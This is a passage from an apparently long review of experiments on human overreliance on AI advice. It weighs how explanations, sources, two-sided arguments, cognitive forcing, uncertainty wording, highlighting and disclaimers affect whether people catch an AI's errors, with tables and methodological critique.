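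Explanations can increase overreliance and still reduce mistakes overall. When responses had no sources, explanations raised participants' average accuracy across right and wrong answers from 44.5% to 47.7%, because participants gained more on the right answers than they lost on the wrong ones. The net benefit would be larger with an AI that is right more than half the time, though explanations would still make its users more likely to accept each error.

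Marusich and Dhooghe (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations of varying persuasiveness that a language model had written. These explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions. People who saw them were about as accurate as those who saw the prediction alone, regardless of how persuasive the explanations were.

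*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that written explanations can help people accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. It tested several forms of support on law school admission questions, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who read a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right predictions and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, both the highest figures of any condition. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the prediction and 55.5% for those who read explanations by experts.

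This differs sharply from what Bansal and colleagues found with the same type of question. One possible reason is that their arguments were very short and a person wrote each one to support its option, whereas a language model's argument for a wrong option may have a gap that readers can see. It also matters that readers can test an argument about a logic question using only the question itself, which they can't do with a claim about how much water human skin contains. Vasconcelos, who led the maze experiments, argues in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* that people engage more with an explanation that is simpler than the task. Even in this favourable case, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

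An explanation sometimes exposes the error by contradicting itself, as three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted wrong answers in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and in 83.3% when it was consistent.

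Kim and colleagues did not create or randomly assign these contradictions. The contradictions occurred in the explanations for three questions, so some of the 13.6-point difference may come from the questions themselves. About 70% of people still accepted the answer, even though the contradiction was in one short paragraph that required no special knowledge to understand.

### Sources and retrieved passages

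In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the only addition that helped people both reject wrong answers and accept right ones. They did so when answers had no explanation, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 10.0 points and raising acceptance of right ones by 6.2 points. When answers already had an explanation, sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 5.9 points and barely changed acceptance of right ones.

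Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click and 19.5% when there were no sources. Those who clicked still accepted the error in 63% of cases. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Broken or irrelevant links might make an answer look more credible without helping anyone check it.

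If the rates in the table applied at every level of AI accuracy, people would give the most right answers with sources alone when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time, and with sources plus an explanation when it was right more often. A designer with a good model would then include the explanation, unless they were mainly worried about a rare but serious error.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's explanations with evidence that people could read for themselves. Eighty crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Half were true, and all came from a dataset that other crowdworkers had written to fool readers. The researchers retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each claim and had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) use them to write a verdict with a short explanation. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

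The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16. The next table shows how often each group judged claims correctly, split by whether ChatGPT got the claims right or wrong. The groups that did not see ChatGPT's verdict judged the same kinds of claims.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
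| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation accepted the error 65% of the time. People who saw only the claim made the same error 51% of the time, so the explanation accounts for about 14 points. Overall, people were nearly as accurate with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but they took about two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations.

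The comparison with passages is flawed because people who read ChatGPT's explanation also saw its verdict, while those who read only the passages did not. The passages group may have done better on ChatGPT's errors because they had not seen a wrong answer, rather than because the passages helped them find the right one. The group given both passages and explanation is a fairer comparison, since they also saw the verdict. They got 43% of these claims right, compared with 35% for the group given only the explanation, but with 16 people per group this difference was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which everyone saw an answer, is therefore better evidence that outside sources reduce overreliance.

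The two groups caught errors in different ways. People who had only the explanation relied most often on contradictions in it, which they cited in 40.7% of the cases where they rightly rejected it. For instance, ChatGPT called a true claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details that confirmed the claim. People who also had the passages mostly relied on those (63.5%). GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and newer ones may contradict themselves less often. Their users would then see fewer errors but might find the remaining ones harder to notice.

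### Arguments for both sides

Another remedy is to show people an argument against the model's answer as well as one for it. Si and colleagues gave one group two ChatGPT arguments, one supporting the claim and one refuting it. On claims that ChatGPT's ordinary one-sided explanation got wrong, this group was right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people given that explanation. On claims it got right, the group's accuracy was lower, at 73% compared with 87%. Since ChatGPT was usually right, the losses affected far more claims than the gains.

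The fall occurred because ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a falsehood. One false claim credited the manager Joe Torre with the third-most wins in baseball history. ChatGPT repeated this ranking in its supporting argument but correctly ranked him fifth in its refuting argument. A reader without the passages had no way to tell which ranking was wrong. Participants most often decided by judging which argument sounded stronger. In about a quarter of cases, they noticed that both arguments supported the same conclusion, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one.

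This group also saw no separate recommendation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on ChatGPT's errors came from the opposing argument and how much from the missing recommendation. Bansal and colleagues kept the recommendation. In one condition, the AI always highlighted words supporting both answers, and in another it did so only when its confidence was low. Seven of the AI's eight errors in each set of reviews fell in the low-confidence half, so the second condition showed counterarguments for most of the errors. People agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence reviews, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

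### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

In September 2026, Wright reported in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that an AI's written reasons had led evaluators to turn down promising ideas. The report was based on an earlier experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), described in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to a global health challenge. One group worked without AI, another saw a recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), identifies the model as GPT-4 and the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners.

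Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than those without it, especially when the AI recommended rejection. Adding rationales made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions compared with the recommendation alone. Rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria had the most influence. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding about contradictions, since people in both experiments seem to have treated coherence as a sign that the answer was right.

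The reported benefits changed between versions. In the 2025 paper, Lane and colleagues report that both AI groups made better decisions than evaluators working alone. The newer version that Wright quotes reports an improvement only from the bare recommendations. It also reports that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which an evaluator rightly rejects a flawed recommendation, and substantially increased how many good proposals evaluators turned down. In both versions, the rationales brought more compliance without better decisions, so that is the safer conclusion.

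A "good" proposal here is one that a panel of experts would have advanced. An early-stage idea can't be checked against a known answer, and some of the rejected proposals might have failed anyway. The experiment therefore measures departures from expert judgment, a weaker standard than the known answers in the fact-checking experiments. However, its evaluators were doing real screening work rather than answering trivia, and the AI made its errors without researchers planting them.

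Lane and colleagues attribute the lost overrides to evaluators reading the rationale instead of checking the proposal. Eye-tracking results in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) give this some support. Explanations of the AI's advice drew people's gaze towards the explanation and away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. But people accepted no more of the advice than they did without explanations, so looking less at the evidence does not always increase acceptance.

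## When people check and when they do not

Sources help only the people who open them, and most participants in the experiment with the fictional model Theta never opened one. Opening a source takes effort, which is wasted if the AI was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose maze experiments date from 2023, therefore treat overreliance as a choice. They argue that people, usually without realizing it, weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

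### The cost-benefit account

A person who has the AI's answer in front of her can accept it, which costs almost nothing. Or she can engage with the task, either by solving it herself or by using the explanation to test the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the choice in words, but it fits into a simple inequality. She checks when

$$(p - q) \times G > C$$

where

- *p* is her chance of ending on the right answer if she checks,
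- *q* is the chance, as she sees it, that the AI is already right,
- *G* is how much more a right answer is worth to her than a wrong one, in money, satisfaction or avoided trouble,
- *C* is the effort of checking, by whichever route is easier: solving the task from scratch or going through the explanation.

An explanation makes people more willing to check an AI's answer only if it reduces the effort of checking, so it must be easier to follow than the task is to solve. Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't meet this condition. Judging whether a review is positive takes so little effort that highlighting words saves none, while a written argument about an admission-test question can be as tiring to follow as the question is to answer.

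*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) formally derives nearly the same condition and concludes from it that a person who knows she is more accurate than the AI can still be better off deferring, because the extra accuracy is worth less to her than the effort. Accepting an AI's error is therefore not always the result of bad reasoning.

### Five experiments with mazes

The researchers varied the effort required by changing the size of the mazes. Participants had to find the true exit among four possible ones. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback, then did the test mazes without it. The five experiments involved 731 people in total, and the second and third reused groups from earlier experiments.

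The table gives the main estimates for overreliance. A positive number means that people accepted more errors in the condition named first.

| Experiment | Comparison | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium maze against easy maze, answer only | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| 1 | Easy maze: answer only against highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 1 | Medium maze: answer only against highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
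| 1 | Hard maze: answer only against highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| 2 | Medium maze: written directions against highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | Hard maze: written directions against highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 4 | Hard maze: 1-cent bonus against 50-cent bonus | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| 4 | Hard maze: answer only against highlighted path | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

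The paper gives no unit for these numbers, but they are probably differences in log odds, the usual scale for a yes-or-no outcome. They can't be percentage points, because one interval in the third experiment runs up to 153.76, and two rates can't differ by more than 100 points. If they are log odds, people doing hard mazes in the first experiment had nearly six times the odds of accepting an error when they saw no path.

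**Task difficulty.** The first experiment (340 people) used easy, medium and hard mazes, which were 10, 25 and 50 squares a side. Half the participants saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. With the answer alone, people accepted more of the AI's errors on medium mazes than on easy ones, as expected if bigger mazes take more effort to check. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance when the maze was hard. The researchers had also predicted a reduction for medium mazes but did not find a clear one.

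They had also predicted no difference on easy mazes. They count this prediction as confirmed, but the data are too imprecise to confirm or reject it, because the interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on hard mazes.

**Harder explanations.** In the second experiment, 170 new participants got the path as written directions (such as "left, up, right") beside the maze. They accepted more errors than the people in the first experiment who had seen the path highlighted. In an unplanned analysis, written directions did no better or worse than the answer alone.

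**Easier explanations.** The third experiment was exploratory and added only 31 people, all on hard mazes. For 16 of them, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. For the other 15, it turned blue after the wall, and none of them accepted an error. That result is based on only about 45 decisions. It is also hard to see how a real system could offer such an explanation, since a program able to colour the illegal part of its path could have rejected the path instead.

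**Payment.** In the fourth experiment, 114 people did half of their hard mazes for 1 cent per right answer and half for 50 cents. They accepted fewer errors at the higher rate. Checking that raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 100% is worth 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower. In the first three experiments, participants got a flat $4 whatever they answered, so any benefit they saw in checking was not financial. Some said they enjoyed the mazes, which would make checking less of a burden than it is in most office work.

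The fifth experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation of the AI's answer. The 76 participants chose between doing a maze with the answer alone for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation as well for fewer credits, starting at 50. The lower offer rose or fell after each choice, and the explanation's value to a person was the number of credits they were still willing to give up after five choices. People valued a highlighted path about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones (interval 5 to 29), and about 19 credits, or roughly 2 cents, more than written directions (interval 10 to 28).

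Vasconcelos and colleagues take these prices as evidence that people choose strategically when to check. But a highlighted path also lets people finish sooner, whether or not they use it to catch errors. The researchers measured the prices on medium mazes, where their first experiment had found no clear reduction in overreliance when people saw a highlighted path rather than the answer alone.

A larger difficulty is that nobody observed whether participants checked the answers. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which researchers often conflate. Ten of the 18 studies in their overview, including the maze experiments, examine only reliance. A participant who accepted a wrong exit may not have checked it, or may have traced the path and missed the wall. Turning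 the path blue would help in either case. The payment experiment is therefore the best evidence that participants choose whether to check, because the bonus changed while the mazes and explanations stayed equally hard to read.

The researchers also report two earlier attempts with questions about Wikipedia passages, which were one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one. The effects looked small, and the researchers stopped early. Their explanation is that people could skim five paragraphs for keywords almost as easily as one, and many participants did describe skimming. This is plausible, but unless researchers measure effort beforehand, they can always dismiss a task in which explanations made no difference as too easy.

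### A path and a list of words

Whether an explanation makes an answer easier to check depends on what it contains. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that verifying must take less effort than solving the task. They compare mazes to a family of computer science problems whose solutions take a long time to find but can be checked quickly. For example, it may take an enormous search to colour a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

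A path through a maze works in the same way. The user follows the line, and if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. She doesn't need to trust the AI or know how it searched. A broken path is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong, since another route may lead to the same exit. In the maze experiments it was a reliable sign of error only because the researchers drew broken paths for wrong answers and sound ones for right answers.

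Suppose that a classifier calls a hotel review fake and highlights the words "luxury" and "amazing". The highlighting may show exactly which words influenced the classifier, but real guests write "amazing" too. The reader still has to judge the review herself, so checking takes as much effort as before. If the words match her own suspicions, she feels confirmed, and if they don't, she can usually think of a reason why the classifier picked them. Fok and Weld argue that it hardly matters whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning faithfully, although much research on explanations has aimed at exactly that. Highlighted text does allow verification when it is a passage from a trusted source that contains the answer to a factual question.

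They support the argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They count no such gain in 21 of the other 24. The remaining three showed a gain, but people given only the AI's answer and its confidence also achieved it.

The split is very clean, perhaps partly because Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results had been published. Some of their classifications are debatable. They class written reasons for answers about long texts as unverifiable in one experiment but verifiable in another, where the reasons were interactive. Their argument is more convincing than the count. It also applies to systems that act, since users of *HANSEL* (2026) checked a web agent's answers faster when they had interactive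 evidence.

### Easy decisions and hard ones

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, had 200 people read short biographies and pick each person's profession from five options. The AI was a simple word-counting classifier. About half of the participants also saw which words had counted most for and against the classifier's answer. These highlights reduced overreliance when decisions were easy, but the benefit disappeared as decisions got harder, which seems at first to contradict the maze results.

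The two teams mean different things by "hard". A large maze takes more work than a small one, but anyone who does the work finds a single clear answer. A hard biography is no longer than an easy one. It is hard because it fits several professions, a physician or a surgeon for example, and more reading won't settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues measured this by having participants classify biographies without AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty of a biography is

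$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

This gives 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five options. Scores for the 14 biographies the AI got wrong ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where 47% did. The researchers had left out biographies on which most people in a pre-test made the same error as the AI, so that agreement with the AI would more likely reflect its influence.

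At the easy end of the scale, people without highlights had about three times the odds of accepting an error as people with them. The estimates imply that the advantage of highlights disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of unaided people agree, and reversed slightly beyond it. The evidence for this pattern is thin, because the interaction between highlights and difficulty was only just significant (*p* = 0.039) and depends on 14 biographies. The researchers also compared both groups with the choices people had made without AI. Wrong advice increased agreement with the AI's error at every level of difficulty, and the increase was not significantly smaller with highlights, even for easy biographies.

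The inequality explains the result for the hard biographies well. When several professions fit, careful reading barely improves a person's chance of being right, so *p* is close to *q* and there is little to gain, however easy the check is. It explains the result for the easy biographies less well, because the highlights should have saved almost no effort there, and Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect. They now suggest that people who know the answer have something to check the AI against. But those people could have rejected the error without highlights, so this does not explain what the highlights added. Perhaps seeing that the classifier relied on an irrelevant word draws people's attention to an answer they would otherwise have accepted, but the experiment did not test this.

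### Who checks a chatbot's answer

In the maze and biography experiments, people had no source to consult other than the AI. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reported an experiment in which 199 people answered six factual questions using any source they liked, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed them correct answers to three of the questions and wrong answers to the other three. A button next to each answer opened a web search. Participants earned a small reward for accuracy.

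Checking depended far more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary websites on all six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 checked some answers but not others. Whether the chatbot was right did not affect how often people checked, but they checked more often when they thought a question was difficult for a chatbot. People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer websites and sent the chatbot more messages.

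Yazan and colleagues describe this trust as something people had before the task, but they measured it afterward. A participant who had just caught the chatbot in an error may have reported less trust as a result. The sample is also unusual, because most people who began the survey gave up when they learned they had to install the extension.

Opening websites did not make people more accurate, probably because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict. One question was which non-primates first recognized themselves in a mirror. The version of the chatbot that gave wrong answers named Asian elephants. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, but the elephant study became more famous and many pages describe it as the first, so someone who checked could easily find the wrong answer confirmed.

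People who tended to consult a second AI were more accurate, and the researchers recommend the practice. But in their own analysis, the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted other AIs more than usual. The higher accuracy may therefore be due to the kind of people who consult a second AI rather than to the consulting itself.

People's accounts of their checking sound more selective than the behavior the extension recorded. Asked afterwards how they had decided, 115 of the 199 described checking under certain conditions, but only 54 had opened websites on some questions but not others. In a separate survey, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of respondents said they always verify factual content, and several described it as routine rather than a sign of distrust. In the recorded sessions, 68% opened a website at least once and 41% did so on every question.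 These are different people, and some may have checked in other ways, but "always" looks like an exaggeration. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) likewise found that people value checking without doing it consistently. In its survey, 38.9% said high stakes prompt them to double-check, which the inequality predicts when *G* is large.

### Effort, trust or habit

The rival account is that people defer to the AI out of habit, or because they trust it more than it deserves, without weighing whether to check. Trust is only partly a rival explanation, because it is also part of the inequality. Someone who thinks the AI is nearly always right has a high *q* and sees little point in checking. The accounts predict different responses to changes in effort, payment and trust. If effort matters, making a check easier or a right answer more valuable should reduce overreliance even when trust stays the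 same. If trust matters, changing it should have an effect even when effort and payment stay the same. If people defer out of habit, none of these changes should have much effect.

The maze experiment on payment supports the effort account. The same people worked with the same AI at both rates, without feedback, so they had little reason to trust it less when 50 cents were at stake. Habit alone would not explain the change either. The results with written directions also count against one version of the trust account, in which any explanation makes people more trusting, although in other experiments the fluent explanations of language models did lead people to accept more errors. The maze experiments cannot show that trust is unimportant, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately kept it out by calling the system just "the AI", calling its answers "suggestions" and saying nothing about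 its accuracy. In their pilots, small changes such as giving the AI a name had affected the results.

Two other results do point to trust. In the experiments with the persuasive adviser, students who had seen proof of its earlier errors gave up right answers less often, even though checking was no easier. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave half of their participants a warm chatbot and the other half a neutral one. Both offered the same facts and links, but the warm one opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. People with the warm chatbot checked about as much but agreed with its wrong answers more often. The effect was modest, and their accuracy was not significantly lower.

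The best evidence that checking is a habit is that people consistently checked either every answer or none. But the reward was the same for every question and the search button was always one click away, so people had little reason to vary. Someone who finds searching tedious would skip it on all six questions, whether out of habit or after weighing the effort against the reward each time. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying the reward from question to question and recording which pages people open.

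People can also stop weighing whether to check and act out of habit. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people misjudge how much time and effort AI saves them on simple tasks, and that using it makes the misjudgment worse and further use more likely. The study concerns the decision to use AI, but people could misjudge the effort of checking in the same way. Someone who overestimates *C* will skip checks worth making, and won't learn how little effort they take if she never makes them.

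## Delays, uncertainty wording and other aids to checking

If people skip checks out of habit, a designer can try to break the habit. Researchers have made users wait for the AI's answer, worded the answer to express uncertainty, highlighted its uncertain parts and left out its conclusion. Any of these can lower overreliance by helping people spot errors, or just by making them reject more answers, including correct ones.

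### Deciding first, waiting and asking

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a first impression before it becomes a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this technique, called cognitive forcing, to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and form a general view of whether the AI is competent. Their designs were meant to make people think about each case.

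The 199 American crowdworkers saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrates, though it was visible in the photograph, and recommended removing an ingredient that contained few.

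In one forcing design, people made a decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion and were told that the AI was processing the image. In a third, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. In two comparison designs, people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of these designs also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Another group had no AI.

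When the AI was wrong, people accepted its choice of ingredient to remove in 64% of cases if they saw it immediately and in 48% with cognitive forcing. They found the right ingredient in 8% of cases without forcing and 27% with it. People who had no AI found it in 49% of cases on the same meals, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which one a designer should choose.

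Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. They found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Since three quarters of the suggestions were right, these averages imply that accuracy on right suggestions fell from about 72% to about 67%. This small loss nearly cancelled the gain on wrong suggestions because it applied to three times as many meals.

The results were less favourable for the full decision, which also included choosing the replacement. People accepted 26% of wrong suggestions with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance. By the same calculation, they followed about 41% of right suggestions with forcing and 46% without. Acceptance fell by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong.

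Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Their evidence is mainly correlational: people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. In the direct comparison, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5 against 2.64), but they did not find the task harder, and their trust in the system and wish to use it were not significantly lower.

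To see who benefited, the researchers also split participants by Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the half who enjoyed it more, forcing cut acceptance of wrong ingredients from 77% to 57%. In the other half, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think and could widen the gap between the two groups.

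The evidence for that is fairly weak, because a significant result in one half and not in the other does not show that the halves differ. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both halves find the right ingredient, by 21 points in the first and 17 in the second. A larger gap appeared only in the full decision, where accuracy on the AI's errors rose from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed thinking and from 3% to 6% in the other. The half who enjoyed thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the other half did.

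### Saying "I'm not sure"

The words that introduce an answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers 4% of the time when they began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". The rate was 68% for "I would answer it's", which doesn't mention certainty. All the figures are multiples of 4%, so each may come from only about 25 responses, but chance could hardly produce differences this large.

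In a 2024 experiment on medical questions, Kim and colleagues used eight yes-or-no answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. They deliberately added an expression of doubt to half of them at random, although such phrases would ideally appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. One group read first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and another read impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). A third group read the answers without any doubt, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone could follow the links or search the web.

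| | No doubt expressed | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person expressions of doubt significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The AI was right half the time, so accuracy would not have changed if agreement had fallen equally for right and wrong answers. Agreement must therefore have fallen more for wrong answers. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues also suggests that the improvement came from less overreliance, though much overreliance remained.

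The expressions of doubt were placed at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped people find errors because they led them to check the web. When an answer included first-person doubt, people said they had done their own search in 34.1% of cases, compared with 23.0% when it did not, and they based fewer final answers on the AI. Some wrote that they had followed the links or gone to Google because the AI sounded unsure.

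Seeing the AI express doubt about some answers may also have made people wary of the rest. In the first-person group, people were right on 73.6% of the questions where the AI expressed no doubt, compared with 63.9% in the group that never saw it express doubt. The two figures come from separate statistical models, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The first-person group also had less desire to use the system, which fits this explanation, and one participant called the AI "very non-committal".

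The impersonal wording had smaller effects that were not significant, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise language matters. But the two wordings did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, only in how much people wanted to use the system. Within the impersonal group, agreement dropped from 84.7% to 70.9% when an answer included an expression of doubt, a larger drop than in the first-person group. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence for expressing doubt than for doing so in the first person.

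People with no AI were the most accurate, and they were faster than people whose AI expressed no uncertainty (1.57 minutes per question versus 2.13). An AI that is wrong half the time is a poor aid however it phrases its answers. With a much more accurate AI, fewer of the extra searches would find an error.

### Coloured marks on a search answer

A tool can also express doubt about a single figure or word. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people choose between two sport utility vehicles for a delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 American crowdworkers made five choices each, using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5.

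The researchers gave everyone the same last pair because the model tended to get one of the two vehicles wrong. When asked about the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, it often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This made the 4Runner seem to have less cargo space than the other vehicle, when it had more.

People who used the language model finished faster than those who used a search engine, made fewer but more complex queries, and found the search more satisfying. Their choices were about as accurate as the search-engine group's when the model's information was reliable, but they relied on the model too much when it was wrong. This fits Marcoccia and colleagues' suspicion that a chatbot carries more risk than a web search.

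In the second experiment, some users of the language model saw coloured marks showing how confident the model was in parts of its reply. The marks helped people spot wrong information substantially more often and make more accurate decisions overall, while most other measures stayed the same. The marks do not seem to have made people reject much more correct information.

This case is favourable for such marks because each decision depended on a few numbers, so a mark could show the user the exact number to check and ask about again. The marks also depend on the model being less confident where it is wrong. If the model confidently repeats a common mistake, the error will be unmarked, and a user who has learned to rely on the marks might check it less closely.

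### Three aids on the same questions

Bo and colleagues tested the coloured marks again in their 2024 experiment, together with two other aids. Each participant answered two of the admission-test questions and made two of the jar estimates. About 100 people got the advice without any aid, and about 100 got each of these versions:

- **Disclaimer.** Below the advice stood a fixed sentence that reminded people to verify the information, because the model might lack context.
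- **Highlighting.** Words to which the model had assigned a low probability when it generated them appeared in red or, if they were only slightly uncertain, pink.
- **Implicit answer.** The advice argued for an option without naming it, or set out a calculation without the last step, so people had to work out the recommendation themselves.

Each cell below shows the percentage of helpful advice that people followed, then the percentage of harmful advice they followed (the overreliance rate), with the ratio of the two in brackets. A jar estimate counts as helpful advice if it is closer to the truth than the person's own first guess. The three rows for estimates use the three thresholds for how far a person must move towards the estimate to count as following it.

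| | No aid | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 66 / 56 (1.17) | 71 / 44 (1.62) | 52 / 38 (1.35) | 58 / 37 (1.54) |
| Estimates: any movement | 91 / 85 (1.07) | 91 / 78 (1.17) | 93 / 77 (1.20) | 67 / 57 (1.18) |
| Estimates: over halfway | 80 / 61 (1.32) | 74 / 53 (1.38) | 80 / 58 (1.37) | 45 / 45 (1.01) |
| Estimates: nearly all the way | 47 / 32 (1.45) | 39 / 21 (1.91) | 30 / 23 (1.34) | 34 / 33 (1.03) |

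Overreliance was lower with an aid in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and significantly lower in five. The ratio improved significantly in only one comparison, the disclaimer on the logic questions. None of the aids significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

This pattern could arise just because people reject more advice overall. For example, an aid might make people ignore a quarter of the suggestions they would otherwise have followed, whether good or bad. On the logic questions, they would then follow 49.5% of helpful advice instead of 66%, and 42% of harmful advice instead of 56%. Overreliance would fall by 14 points, but the ratio between the two rates would not change, and nobody would have become better at spotting errors.

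The figures for highlighting on the logic questions (52% and 38%) are close to this imaginary case. Taken at face value, they mean that highlighting led people to reject 18 more of every 100 pieces of harmful advice, but also 14 more of every 100 pieces of helpful advice. Highlighting would therefore lead to more good decisions only if at least 44% of the advice that contradicted people was harmful. If the AI were right in 80 of 100 disagreements, people would choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's about 62 times without highlighting and 54 times with it. The loss of helpful advice was not statistically significant, so the true loss could be smaller.

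Highlighting helped in the search experiments but may have failed here because it relied on the model's word probabilities. An admission-test argument goes wrong in a step of reasoning, and the model may write the faulty step in entirely predictable words. The researchers had also steered the model towards whichever answer they needed, so its word probabilities were a poor guide to where it would naturally err. Highlighting also made people less confident, and they found the advice less accurate and less helpful.

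The implicit answer did most harm on the estimates, where people had to finish a calculation to learn what the AI recommended. Many seem to have ignored the advice instead, and by the halfway measure they followed helpful and harmful advice equally often. Bo and colleagues link this to the cost-benefit account, since working out the answer probably took more effort than it seemed worth. Those who did engage needed time, and relative to their first attempt, people spent nearly twice as long on this version of the advice as on the plain one.

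The disclaimer was an exception. It took almost no extra time, and the figures improved for both helpful and harmful advice. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit. But the improvement in the ratio was only just significant (*p* = 0.04) and was based on two logic questions. It was also one of 12 such comparisons, with no correction for multiple testing. The estimates showed no reliable improvement.

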